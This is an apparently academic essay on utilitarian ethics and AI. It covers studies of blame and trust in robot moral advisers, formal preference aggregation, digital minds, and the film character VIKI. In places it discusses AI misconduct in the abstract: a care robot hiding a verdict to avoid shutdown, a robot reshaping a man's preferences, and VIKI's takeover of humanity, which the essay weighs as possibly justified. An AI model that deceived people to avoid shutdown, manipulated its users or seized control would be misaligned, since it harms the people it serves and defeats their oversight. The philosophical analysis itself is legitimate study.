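What an agent should do, how wrong its act was and how much blame it deserves are separate questions. For example, someone can think a robot should divert the train without thinking it is wicked if it doesn't. The later results make more sense when we keep these questions separate.

The evidence that people think robots and humans should act differently is strongest in footbridge cases. It is weak in ordinary trolley cases. The 2015 finding from the coal mine dilemma conflicts with the 2023 finding, and *Humans, machines, and double standards?* cites several studies suggesting that people want similar choices from human drivers and self-driving cars.

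Most of the later studies found little or no difference in how wrong people judged the choices of robots and humans to be. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* also reviews work by Komatsu and colleagues, who found that neither the type of agent nor what it chose affected how wrong people thought the choice was. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) varied what an agent knew and whether harm followed, and found only marginal differences in how wrong people judged the actions of a robot, a human and a company to be.

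The studies disagree most about blame. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, people blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in three of four conditions. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes contrasting results from Yuyan Zhang and colleagues. In their third experiment, people thought an AI's choice no more wrong than a human's, but in the trolley case they considered it less permissible and blamed the AI more. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that people are biased towards blaming driverless cars and that language models show the same bias.

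These studies used different stories and scales, so one failure to replicate doesn't refute the coal-mine result. But the failure is a reason not to treat that result as a general law that people forgive robots for utilitarian killing and condemn them for not acting.

### Advice from a machine

Many people already ask chatbots what they ought to do. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) compared robot and human advisers. Mean blame was 4.2 for the robot and 3.3 for the human when the adviser recommended action, and 5.3 and 3.4 when the adviser recommended inaction. The larger gap for inaction resembles the coal-mine pattern, but the test of whether the two gaps differ was inconclusive. The evidence that people blamed robot advisers more overall is much stronger.

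Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,008 people read two dilemmas and gave their own view of each before seeing an adviser's. Each participant saw either two human advisers or two AI advisers. One gave utilitarian advice, appealing to the greater good, and the other said that killing is just wrong. In one kind of dilemma, the death was a means of saving others, as when a man must smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find a group in hiding; in the other, it was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from several patients into a room with one person.

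People trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, even when the advice was identical. They were also less willing to rely on the AI again and more inclined to blame someone who followed its advice.

People trusted the utilitarian adviser less than the non-utilitarian one when the death was a means and more when it was a side effect, with no significant difference across all the dilemmas together. This roughly matched their own views, since 70 per cent favoured the utilitarian act when the death was a side effect and 42 per cent when it was a means. Myers and Everett therefore adjusted for how far each participant agreed with the advice, and found that people then trusted the non-utilitarian adviser more in both kinds of dilemma.

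The second study, with 1,030 people, kept the dilemmas in which the death was a means and added two about impartial beneficence. In one, a man can give the money he has saved for charity to the Against Malaria Foundation, where it would save many children's lives, or use it to help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. In the beneficence dilemmas, 22 per cent of answers were utilitarian, compared with 45 per cent in those about killing. People trusted the utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma.

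Myers and Everett report that disagreement with the advice accounted for the distrust over beneficence but not for all of the distrust over killing. That would mean a utilitarian's willingness to kill lowers trust beyond the effect of disagreement, while giving to strangers does not. The beneficence result needs checking because the published table lists the effect of the advice with an F of 74.49 and a p-value of 0.861. With this many participants, an F that large would be highly significant.

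The second study also asked how surprising the advice was. People expected utilitarian advice from an AI more than from a human. The last two studies approached this from the other side, by showing a pattern of advice and asking who had probably given it. In the final one, 377 people read about an armed man who will blow up an office unless an employee kills a colleague at random. The employee was first a man and then a woman, and the number of lives at stake rose from five to about 1,000. Four advisers responded:

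- The utilitarian always said to kill.
- The non-utilitarian always said not to.
- The responsive adviser changed to killing when 1,000 lives were at stake.
- The erratic adviser changed to killing when the employee was a woman.

Participants learned that at least one of the four advisers was an AI. When asked which was most likely to be the AI, 48.5 per cent chose the utilitarian, about twice what random guessing would give. Participants most often picked the non-utilitarian as the human, at 38.2 per cent, and also trusted it most. They trusted the erratic adviser least. They trusted the responsive adviser no more than the utilitarian, although changing one's mind when 995 more lives are at stake seems quite reasonable.

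These findings concern trust in brief written advice. Participants did not talk with an adviser or have to act on its advice. They generally rated the AI's trustworthiness above the middle of the scale, so the study supports the claim that people trust an AI less than a human much better than the claim that they distrust it.

### Why a machine might get different treatment

One explanation is that people hold machines to a different norm. But "expecting" a machine to make a utilitarian choice can mean either demanding it or predicting it. Malle and colleagues found that people thought a robot *should* sacrifice one person to save four. Myers and Everett found that people thought an AI *would* give utilitarian advice, and the same people trusted such advice less when it meant killing someone as a means to an end. That prediction is not a norm, and may even be a reason for wariness.

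If people hold machines to a separate moral norm, it doesn't seem to be "maximise total welfare". *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue dilemma in which the agent has to act. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing the two people who had caused the accident. A utilitarian counts the culprits' lives like anyone else's, so on numbers alone the robot should save the two. Earlier experiments could not reveal this preference because they only compared a utilitarian act with doing nothing. People also don't seem to regard machines as moral experts. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that they expected a smarter AI to be more moral than a less intelligent one, but not more moral than humans.

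Another explanation is that people doubt machines have minds. In the nine studies of *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found that people were averse to machines making driving, legal, medical and military decisions, partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) supports this with experiments in which people judged machines more like humans when the machines seemed to have more agency, meaning capacities such as planning and thought.

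This explains the general aversion fairly well, but it explains blame less well. In the story, MARK21 has no feelings and Keido has every human feeling, yet people blamed MARK21 about as much as Cyril and gave Keido the lowest rating. Participants in *Guilty Artificial Minds* blamed the company about as much as the human, although a company has no mind of its own in the ordinary sense. Resembling a human doesn't reliably help a robot either. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes two experiments in which people judged the same choice as less moral when a humanlike robot made it than when a human or a machinelike robot did.

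The influence may also run the other way, from the machine's choice to how much mind people see in it, so a correlation between the two can't show which came first. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which, when the stakes were high, people credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency than a warm one, particularly when it gave a utilitarian recommendation.

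People might instead blame the humans behind the machine. Hristova and Grinberg suggest this for MARK21, whose designer may seem responsible for what it does. *Surprising judgments about robot drivers* (2015), based on open-ended survey answers about a driverless train, also describes respondents blaming humans. In the Sofia questionnaire, though, participants rated how blameworthy *the agent* was. If they had moved the blame to a designer, MARK21's score should have fallen, but it stayed close to Cyril's. The suggestion works only if participants used the one available scale to express blame for someone other than the agent. Researchers could test this by letting participants divide the blame among the machine, its designer and its owner.

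None of these explanations fits every result, and they can all be partly true. Doubts about machines' minds have the best experimental support as a reason people don't want machines to decide. It is probably too early to say what causes the differences in blame, which change direction from study to study.

### What a utilitarian should make of this

If Cyril and MARK21 press the same button with the same results, a utilitarian must judge both acts the same way. More people want the machine to press it, but that is not evidence that machines have a special duty to sacrifice people. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* describes many other ways ordinary judgment departs from the theory, such as treating large gifts to distant strangers as admirable but optional. A utilitarian who rejects that view can't consistently treat the same public's opinion of robots as authoritative.

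Public reactions still affect welfare. Utilitarian advice does little good if few people follow it, just as a utilitarian car does little good if few people will buy one. If utilitarian advice did 10 units of good each time someone followed it and more conventional advice did 8, it would do more good overall only if people followed it more than 80 per cent as often. These figures are invented, and we can't get real ones from the studies of trust because they didn't measure what people did with the advice.

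Myers and Everett warn developers not to confuse good advice with advice people favour. A utilitarian can't simply ignore what people favour, but an adviser that always says what users find trustworthy will fail them when their own judgment is worst. Hiding the utilitarian reasoning behind more popular reasons would be risky too, since users who found out would have good grounds to distrust everything else the machine told them.

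A utilitarian can also ask what blaming a machine would achieve, whether or not a machine can deserve blame. Blaming Cyril may change how he and other workers behave, but blaming MARK21 achieves something only if it leads a person to change the software or the way the plant uses it. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, people blamed the robot less when harm followed than when it didn't. This is worrying from a utilitarian point of view because, if the public is most lenient after an injury, its reactions will put little pressure on manufacturers, and regulators would have to apply that pressure instead.

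Myers and Everett also suggest that an AI adviser could raise an unpopular utilitarian option and leave the decision to people, because it may lose less trust than a doctor who suggests the same thing to her patients. They base this on their second study, where, after they adjusted for agreement, advice to kill as a means reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI ones. But their first study used the same two dilemmas and found no significant difference of this kind. People also trusted the AI less than the human to begin with, so a smaller loss of trust doesn't mean they would listen to it.

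## Counting the preferences of agents that are not human

The experiments on blame and trust treated machines as agents whose choices affect humans. A utilitarian also has to ask whether a machine could be among those affected. Preference utilitarians face this question most directly, because they want to satisfy preferences, and many things besides humans behave as if they have them.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, tried to define the whole calculation exactly. Economists usually start from a given list of agents, each with a utility function that assigns a number to every outcome. Oesterheld objects that the physical world contains no such list. A brain obeys the same physical laws as the air around it, so a complete theory has to specify which pieces of matter are agents and what each one wants.

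### A world made of cells

He replaces physics with a cellular automaton, a set of cells that can each be in one of a few states. A fixed rule computes the next state of the whole world from the present one. The definition needs three more terms:

- A history, h, is the full sequence of world states from the start onwards.
- A structure, s, is any finite set of cells at one time step, together with their states. It could be an agent, a rock, or half an agent and some air.
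- A utility function, u, gives every possible history a number.

To find out what a very odd organism wants, Oesterheld suggests, we could put it in different surroundings and watch what it brings about. Some results would tell us little. Disorder increases almost everywhere, with or without the organism, so an increase in disorder is poor evidence that the organism wants it. We would also doubt a bizarre, complicated goal that happened to fit everything it did. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, takes account of both points:

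P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before we look at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a formula that makes a goal less probable the more symbols it takes to describe. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen s from all the structures that could fill those cells. P(s) is the sum of P(s | u) × P(u) over every u, and dividing by it makes the results add up to 1. P(u | s) is the degree to which u counts as the structure's goal. Oesterheld doesn't think the structure has a hidden "true" goal.

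The structure's welfare is then an average over its possible goals:

U(s) = Σ P(u | s) × u(h)

The last step is to add up U(s) for every structure at every time step. The best history is the one with the highest total.

### Two agents and a lamp

Suppose a world consists of seven cells in a row, each on or off. The middle cell is a lamp, structure A fills the three cells to its left, and structure B fills the three to its right. There are only three possible utility functions. "Light" is 1 if the lamp comes on and 0 if it doesn't, "Dark" is the reverse, and "Indifferent" is always 0.

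Three cells can form eight patterns. A's pattern is the only one on the left that tends to light the lamp, while B's is one of four on the right that tend to keep it dark. The priors and the probabilities of choosing each pattern are invented.

| Goal | P(goal) | P(A given goal) | P(goal given A) | P(B given goal) | P(goal given B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
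| Dark | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.36 |
| Indifferent | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6 |

For A and "Light", the numerator is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The three numerators for A add up to 0.2, so the result is 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6. B's preference for darkness comes out weaker because an agent who wanted darkness could equally well have chosen any of four patterns.

If the lamp comes on, A's welfare is 0.6 and B's is 0.04, a total of 0.64. If it stays off, the total is 0.025 + 0.36 = 0.385. The world is therefore better with the lamp on.

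The full formula would also include the lamp by itself, A together with the lamp, and every other combination of cells. Oesterheld expects that for structures that do nothing in particular, nearly all the probability will fall on indifferent utility functions, so these structures will barely affect the total. He therefore doesn't need to distinguish agents from mere objects.

### Thermostats, fragments and infinite sums

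A thermostat would be harder to exclude from the count. It brings a room back to 20 degrees in many different surroundings, few other arrangements of matter do that, and the goal has a short description. Each of these facts raises the probability that keeping the room at 20 degrees is its goal.

Oesterheld accepts that humans have stronger preferences than mice, and mice stronger ones than bacteria or inanimate objects, but his formula doesn't clearly give that ranking. P(u | s) measures how confidently we can attribute a goal u to a structure s, and we can be more confident about what a thermostat is for than about what a teenager wants. Since each structure's probabilities add up to 1, the thermostat could count for about as much as the teenager.

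A hedonist would not count a thermostat's preferences, because it presumably feels nothing. Oesterheld replies that nobody has defined consciousness, life, or personhood precisely enough to identify it in a physical system. That is true, but a vague boundary may still be better than a precise formula that treats a thermostat as equal to a person.

Small agents may also get too much weight. The formula counts every finite set of cells, including A plus any selection of other, idle cells. Idle cells are equally probable whatever the goal, so they cancel out of Bayes' theorem, and each enlarged structure has the same probable goals as A. In a world of 100 cells, if we treat all other cells as idle, a three-cell agent is part of 2⁹⁷ structures and a ten-cell agent is part of 2⁹⁰. The smaller agent's preferences would count 128 times as much, unless many fragments of the larger one also looked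 purposeful. This supports Oesterheld's worry that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the total.

The total is hard to check because it is incomputable. No program could calculate Oesterheld's prior exactly, however long it ran. Applying the formula to our world would also require information about every particle, and specifying P(s | u) requires a settled theory of rational choice, which philosophers don't have.

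If the world never ends, the total may be infinite, or may depend on the order in which we add the terms. To compare two histories, Oesterheld proposes subtracting one's terms from the other's and checking whether the sum of the differences is positive. This works well if the histories differ only for a limited time, but some pairs may remain impossible to compare.

### Does machine ethics favour preferences?

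Oesterheld defends his choice of preference utilitarianism largely by elimination in *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay he first wrote as part of the paper and later published on Reducing Suffering.

Deontologists distinguish between killing and letting die, and between intended and merely foreseen harm. One objection is that these distinctions depend on human habits of thought and may mean nothing to a machine that reasons differently. Another is that even a deontologist identifies an act by its consequences, since there is nothing wrong with bending a forefinger unless it is on a trigger. The victims of a powerful machine would also care about what it did to them, not about its intentions or the rules it followed.

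He rejects hedonism because he sees no way to define pleasure for an arbitrary agent without relying on what that agent prefers. He thinks rule consequentialism either recommends the same acts as act consequentialism or tells a machine to follow rules when breaking them would do more good.

Oesterheld argues for machines that maximise the satisfaction of preferences by answering a common objection to giving a machine any moral theory. The objection is that the machine would follow the theory to a conclusion that nobody wants, such as a dictatorship or a world so pleasant that it is boring. Oesterheld replies that a machine that maximises the satisfaction of preferences won't bring about an outcome that nobody wants. For example, if people don't want doctors to kill patients for their organs, the machine will leave the patients alone, and may even behave like a deontologist.

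The argument from formality is weaker than it looks. Bonnemains and colleagues wrote programs that applied a deontological test and the doctrine of double effect, though only after the designers had labelled the facts. Oesterheld would point out that labelling the facts already involved much of the moral judgment. But his own theory is formal only in the sense that he can write it down, whereas an engineer could already install a narrow rule against entering hazard zones.

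The reply about what nobody wants is sound, but it covers only cases where people agree. Suppose 100 patients and relatives each gain 1 unit of preference satisfaction if a surgeon kills one man for his organs, and the man loses 60. Killing him produces a net gain of 40. Oesterheld could answer that most people would hate to live in such a society, and that these preferences would outweigh the gain. They probably would if the country heard about the killing. But a deontologist wants the man to be safe even if other people don't mind his being killed.

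### What Harsanyi proved

The economist John Harsanyi showed how much follows from agreement alone. He published his aggregation theorem in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns a fixed, finite group of individuals and a set of lotteries, which are gambles over possible outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises:

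1. The ranking of lotteries from each individual's point of view obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

It follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities can represent the overall ranking:

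W(o) = a₁u₁(o) + a₂u₂(o) + … + aₙuₙ(o)

Each u is one individual's utility for outcome o, and each weight a is positive. The premises don't mention adding, yet they imply a weighted sum. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) lists several later proofs and gives another. Nascimento (2025) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if an overall ranking only slightly violates the third premise, its utility function stays close to a weighted sum.

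Critics have challenged the premises. Suppose a hospital has one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients. If it makes no difference who gets the dose, the second premise implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to the first patient. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. A utilitarian can accept that the toss is no better, since the expected number of cures is the same either way.

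The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and nobody's choices reveal them. If we double B's utilities, B's preferences stay the same, but the lamp world is worth 0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68 with the lamp on and 0.025 + 0.72 = 0.745 with it off, so the total is now higher with the lamp off. Oesterheld sets this problem aside in the hope that deriving everyone's utilities by the same method is fair enough. He also mentions limiting every utility function to the range from 0 to 1, but then someone who slightly prefers tea could have as much influence as someone begging for water.

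In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) thought that we could estimate the right scale. His method uses one function for everybody, V(A, R), where A is a person's situation and R describes her psychology, including her upbringing and tastes. Differences between people are differences in R, and psychologists could in principle discover V. He conceded that we will often make mistakes about people from very different backgrounds. We would not know whether the same V applied to a digital mind.

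Economists also dispute whether Harsanyi's sum measures welfare. His utilities come from rankings of gambles. If an outcome is as good for someone as an even chance of her best and worst outcomes, its utility is halfway between the utilities of those two. Amartya Sen objected that this number might not measure how well her life is going. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote him as calling the aggregation theorem "primarily a representation theorem", meaning a result about how to express a ranking in numbers. Greaves replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one.

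That is a good reply for humans, who clearly have well-being of some kind. But it doesn't help us decide which individuals to include, and Harsanyi's theorem takes that list as given. A chess program could rank gambles over board positions with perfect consistency, but we would still need to know whether any position was good *for the program*.

### Copies

The theorem also assumes that the list doesn't change, but software can be copied. If a copy of B is added to the lamp world and the sums include it, the totals become 0.68 with the lamp on and 0.745 with it off, the same as if we had doubled B's weight. Anyone who wanted the lamp off could get that result by copying B.

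Oesterheld's formula counts every copy of an agent separately because it counts every structure wherever and whenever it exists. This seems right for preferences about one's own life. Two copies in pain are presumably twice as bad as one, since each would want its own pain to stop. It seems less obviously right for preferences about the world. If 1,000 identical programs want the same lamp off, the 999 extra copies add no new reason for wanting it off.

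In politics, the remedy might be a rule about making copies. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would change our constitutions, for example by making people share their vote with their copies, and that we could treat digital minds the same way. A utilitarian can support such a rule because it removes the incentive to manufacture voters, but it doesn't reduce the welfare of existing copies.

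### Utility monsters

Robert Nozick attacked utilitarianism with the idea of a utility monster, a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than the rest of us lose. To maximise total welfare, we would apparently have to give it everything, including ourselves. Derek Parfit replied that a life millions of times better than the best human life is hard to imagine, but that a very large population could have the same effect.

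Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have it in several ways. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary", for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If digital minds can have welfare at all, they might qualify for some of these reasons:

- They might cost much less to keep alive, since they need no food, housing or medicine.
- They might think thousands of times faster than humans, and so fit many years of experience into one.
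- Designers could remove the boredom and satiety that limit human pleasures.
- Their pleasures might be more intense. A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, but no single meal can gain it nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineers would not have to follow that pattern.

They also distinguish super-beneficiaries from "super-patients", beings whose interests would matter more than a human's because of their higher moral status. Whether such status is possible is controversial, but the allocation problem arises even without it.

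### One human and many copies

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy that supports one human for a year could support 120 digital minds for a year. Suppose a power station has only that much energy left, and a year of life has a value of 1 for a human or a digital mind. Giving the energy to the human produces a value of 1 and giving it to the digital minds produces 120, so a utilitarian should let the human die.

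The choice is less stark when there is more to share. Suppose the station has 10,000 units for the year and the human needs only one. Having all 10,000 would make her year slightly better, worth 1.1.

| Allocation | Human's welfare | Copies' welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the human | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| One unit to the human, the rest to copies | 1 | 1,199,880 | 1,199,881 |
| Everything to the copies | 0 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |

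The middle row resembles the compromise that Shulman and Bostrom recommend, in which humans get 0.01 per cent of resources. The human gets about 91 per cent of what she could have had, and the copies lose 0.01 per cent. Nearly everyone who is unsure which moral theory is right would accept this compromise.

A strict utilitarian would not, because the bottom row is still better by 119. Doubts about whether the copies have any welfare make little difference. Someone only 2 per cent confident that they do would still expect the last unit to give the copies 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 units of welfare, against 1 for the human. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some ways of handling moral uncertainty lead to giving the super-beneficiaries everything, though they find it more plausible to set something aside for humans. Their compromise therefore depends on a method that does not simply maximise expected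 welfare, or on practical reasons such as avoiding a war between humans and machines.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out weaknesses in the case. Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would need few resources to stay alive, so 120 is only an illustration. They also list rapid copying among the paths to super-beneficiaries, but copying a mind does not make it more efficient. If each copy needed as much energy as the human, a million copies would have no better claim to the last unit than she has. Shulman and Bostrom also don't explain why humans would do almost as well with 0.01 per cent. If new technology let the human in the table use all 10,000 units to make her year worth 5, the compromise would give her only 20 per cent of that value.

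The post also doubts that one mind's strongest pleasure can be more intense than another's. A commenter replies that we could copy a human brain, alter it step by step to intensify its experiences, and compare the result with the original. The commenter adds that one person's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as her greatest pleasure and another's 40 times, so no single adjustment would make their scales match. The original poster concedes that this probably defeats a simple version of the equal-maximum view. Even if that view were right, the human would still lose the last unit, because the factor of 120 came from the cost of living, not from intensity.

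One might try to avoid the problem by not creating super-beneficiaries, though this would not help once they exist. Some philosophers hold that we have duties to make existing people happy but no duty to create happy people, and on that view it would be permissible not to create super-beneficiaries.

Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem either. If a state pays every citizen the same basic income and digital citizens multiply quickly, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. The forum post argues that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments, since many states give disabled people extra support and few people think this is unfair. This answer is convincing for an egalitarian, but a utilitarian counts the human's greater needs against her, because each unit of energy does less good for someone who needs more of it.

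### Machines that serve only human preferences

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed building machines whose sole aim is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour.

Uncertainty about its owner's preferences gives a machine a reason to defer. Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the owner would be glad of the space, which would be worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance that the papers are precious to her, in which case losing them would be worth −20.

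| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Throw the papers out | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Leave them | 0 |
| Ask, and do what she says | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

A robot that is uncertain of a person's preferences should ask her about them. It should also let her switch it off if she reaches for the button, because her reaching for it is evidence that she doesn't want what the robot is about to do. A robot that was certain of her preferences would expect no benefit from doing either. A robot of Russell's kind would normally have reason to reveal an unpopular verdict to its users, whereas HedonMed, the imaginary care robot, had reason to hide one in case they shut it down.

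Counting only human preferences excludes thermostats without requiring a theory of consciousness, and it prevents anyone from gaining influence by copying software. The preferences of animals and digital minds would matter only as far as humans cared about them. If Russell's machine had one unit of energy left and had to choose between saving a human and saving software copies, it would save the human unless people wanted it to save the copies.

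But if the copies can suffer, the machine might let a million of them suffer to spare one person a small expense. A utilitarian can't accept counting only human preferences as a criterion of rightness. It may be a sensible decision procedure for now, while we can't tell which machines have welfare and a mistake in either direction could be enormous. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once used similar privileges to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals, so anyone who adopts this policy should be ready to revise it. Russell's machine would also have to weigh one person's preferences against another's, and Harsanyi's theorem does not provide a way to do so.

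### Preferences that are too easy to satisfy

Russell and Oesterheld both say machines should satisfy preferences, but a satisfied preference isn't always a benefit. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. If welfare is just the satisfaction of preferences, then building a billion such minds would be a way to do good with very few resources, yet it's hard to believe that anyone would be better off.

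Some philosophers have tried to exclude certain preferences, such as sadistic ones or an obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others count a preference only if the individual endorses it on reflection, or if satisfying it brings joy. These conditions would rule out the star-watchers, but Shulman and Bostrom think designers could meet them by creating minds that want friendship and knowledge and easily get both in a virtual world. This result would be less clearly bad, since such minds might have good lives.

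Russell's machines could not raise their score by building star-watchers, but they might raise it by changing what people want. A robot caring for a lonely man could find him company, or could gradually teach him to prefer being alone. If only his final preferences count, the robot succeeds either way, and the second method probably takes less effort. Counting his original preferences instead would rule out that method, but it would also stop the robot from helping him to enjoy something new.

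Many preference utilitarians would count what a person would want if he were well informed and thinking clearly, instead of what he actually wants. This deals with preferences that rest on false beliefs. But a robot would then have to decide which of his preferences were mistakes, and it could not tell which from his behaviour alone. If he turned visitors away every day for a month, the robot would not know whether he liked solitude or was depressed.

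## Superhuman utilitarian agents in fiction and philosophy

A robot that cannot tell whether someone enjoys solitude or is depressed knows too little to decide what is good for that person. Writers have also imagined agents that know almost everything, and these writers disagree about whether such an agent should maximise welfare.

In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, set in 2035, a computer called VIKI controls the robots. They must follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. VIKI comes to apply this law to humanity as a whole. She predicts that people will destroy themselves, so she sends the robots to take control, explaining that "some humans must be sacrificed".

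### Is VIKI a utilitarian?

In *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* (2010), the philosopher Christopher Grau says that VIKI sounds like a utilitarian, even a good one, since nothing in the film suggests her forecast is wrong. Her robots try to avoid deaths, although some people who resist seem to get badly hurt. The film-makers clearly want the audience to side with Del Spooner, the detective who fights her, and Grau asks what exactly she has done wrong.

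VIKI's stated aim in the film *I, Robot* is to ensure humanity's continued existence. This is narrower than a utilitarian's aim, because a species can survive in misery. She acts as a utilitarian would only if survival under her rule also produces the most welfare available, and the plot leaves open whether it does.

Another scene is a clearer case of expected utility. A robot once had to choose between saving Del and saving a young girl from drowning. It saved Del because his chance of survival was 45 per cent and hers was 11 per cent. Del thinks a human would have known that 11 per cent was enough. If the two lives count equally, the robot chose correctly. Saving the girl would be the better choice only if her life were worth more than about 4.1 times as much as Del's. Her longer remaining life can't account for that difference, because if Del had 40 years left, she would need about 164.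 Grau considers whether Del thinks the robot overlooked other factors, such as her family's grief, but finds it more likely that he objects to the robot calculating at all.

### Integrity

Bernard Williams made a similar complaint about human utilitarians. In his example, a man can save either his wife or a stranger. A utilitarian may be able to justify saving the wife, but Williams thought that a man who needed this justification would have "one thought too many". His wife would hope that he saved her simply because she was his wife. Grau points out that telling the man not to calculate doesn't answer this complaint, because the complaint is about what justifies the rescue, not what he thinks while deciding.

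Susan Wolf had a related worry about moral saints, whose devotion to morality leaves them hardly any life of their own. Together these ideas give an argument with four premises:

1. The agent has projects and attachments that make its life meaningful.
2. Utilitarianism requires the agent to set them aside whenever that would produce more welfare.
3. Having to treat them this way damages the agent's identity.
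4. A moral theory should not demand that much of an agent.

The first premise is probably false of VIKI, whose aim of protecting humanity leaves her no private life to give up. The second premise then does not apply to her, and the third is false. The fourth may still be true, but it no longer counts against a utilitarian VIKI.

Grau reaches much the same conclusion about robots in general. Designers largely decide whether a robot has the kind of self that could conflict with impartial morality, and he advises them not to give it one. It may be wrong to give a robot a life of its own and then require it to put duty ahead of that life.

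Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, shows why this advice needs care. He discusses Klara, the robot companion in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, who has humanlike intelligence and emotions and looks back contentedly on years of service. In his view, designing a class of such persons would be ethically like creating a race of slaves, even if they were happy. Grau can reply that a machine with no consciousness or self is not a person. The difficult case is a conscious, intelligent robot whose designers gave it no projects. Such a robot has no integrity for utilitarianism to damage, but Schwitzgebel could say that its designers had already harmed it by leaving it without projects.

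### The separateness of persons

A person can sensibly accept pain at the dentist's this week for comfort next year, because she gets both. John Rawls objected that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, in which one person gets the pain and another the comfort. His objection also has premises that we can check against VIKI:

1. People lead separate lives, so a gain to one does not compensate another for a loss.
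2. Utilitarianism permits imposing a loss on an unwilling person if others gain more.
3. Imposing such a loss violates that person's rights.

None of these premises is about the agent's self, so they are as plausible for VIKI as for a human dictator. Grau therefore rejects robots that would treat humans in a utilitarian way, even though he thinks such robots could escape the integrity objection. A utilitarian can accept the first two premises and dispute the third, because if VIKI respects one person's rights and lets many others die, nobody compensates those who die either.

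Rawls's objection also covers only some of VIKI's victims. If everyone would otherwise die in a catastrophe, most of the people she confines benefit from the takeover, and their complaint is about paternalism. Grau suggests that paternalism offends us largely because the people who practise it often don't have our best interests in mind, but the film gives no reason to doubt VIKI's judgment. The objection applies most clearly to people who die in the takeover but would otherwise have had some good years before the catastrophe.

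Grau proposes a different ethics for robots dealing with one another. He starts from a view that Robert Nozick discussed but did not fully accept, that we may sacrifice animals, but not people, for a greater total benefit. Grau extends this view to robots that can feel but lack an individual identity, so that both humans and other such robots should treat them on utilitarian principles. Most robots in the film act as a unit and sacrifice themselves for the group. Sonny, a robot who questions the purpose of his life, seems to be an individual, and Grau would give him the same protection as humans.

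The proposal is weakest where it infers that robots with no sense of self have no separate lives. If one robot suffers so that another can benefit, the first does not receive the benefit, whether or not it thinks of itself as an individual. Working as a unit doesn't change this, since soldiers also work as a unit and still have separate lives. The proposal would be more convincing for robots that merged their memories and experiences, so that the same mind had both the pain and the benefit. Grau himself mentions Frances Kamm's view that we may not inflict great suffering on one animal to spare many others a little, though simply adding up the suffering could permit it.

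### Hare's archangel

In *Moral Conflicts*, the philosopher R. M. Hare (1978) imagines an archangel whose judgments we should want to match. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. He sees the consequences of every option at once and chooses one that he could accept whichever person in the situation he was going to be. He needs no rules, habits or moral feelings. His opposite is the "prole", a name from George Orwell's *1984*, who cannot reason about morality and has to get all his principles from others, and Hare holds that everyone is a bit of both.

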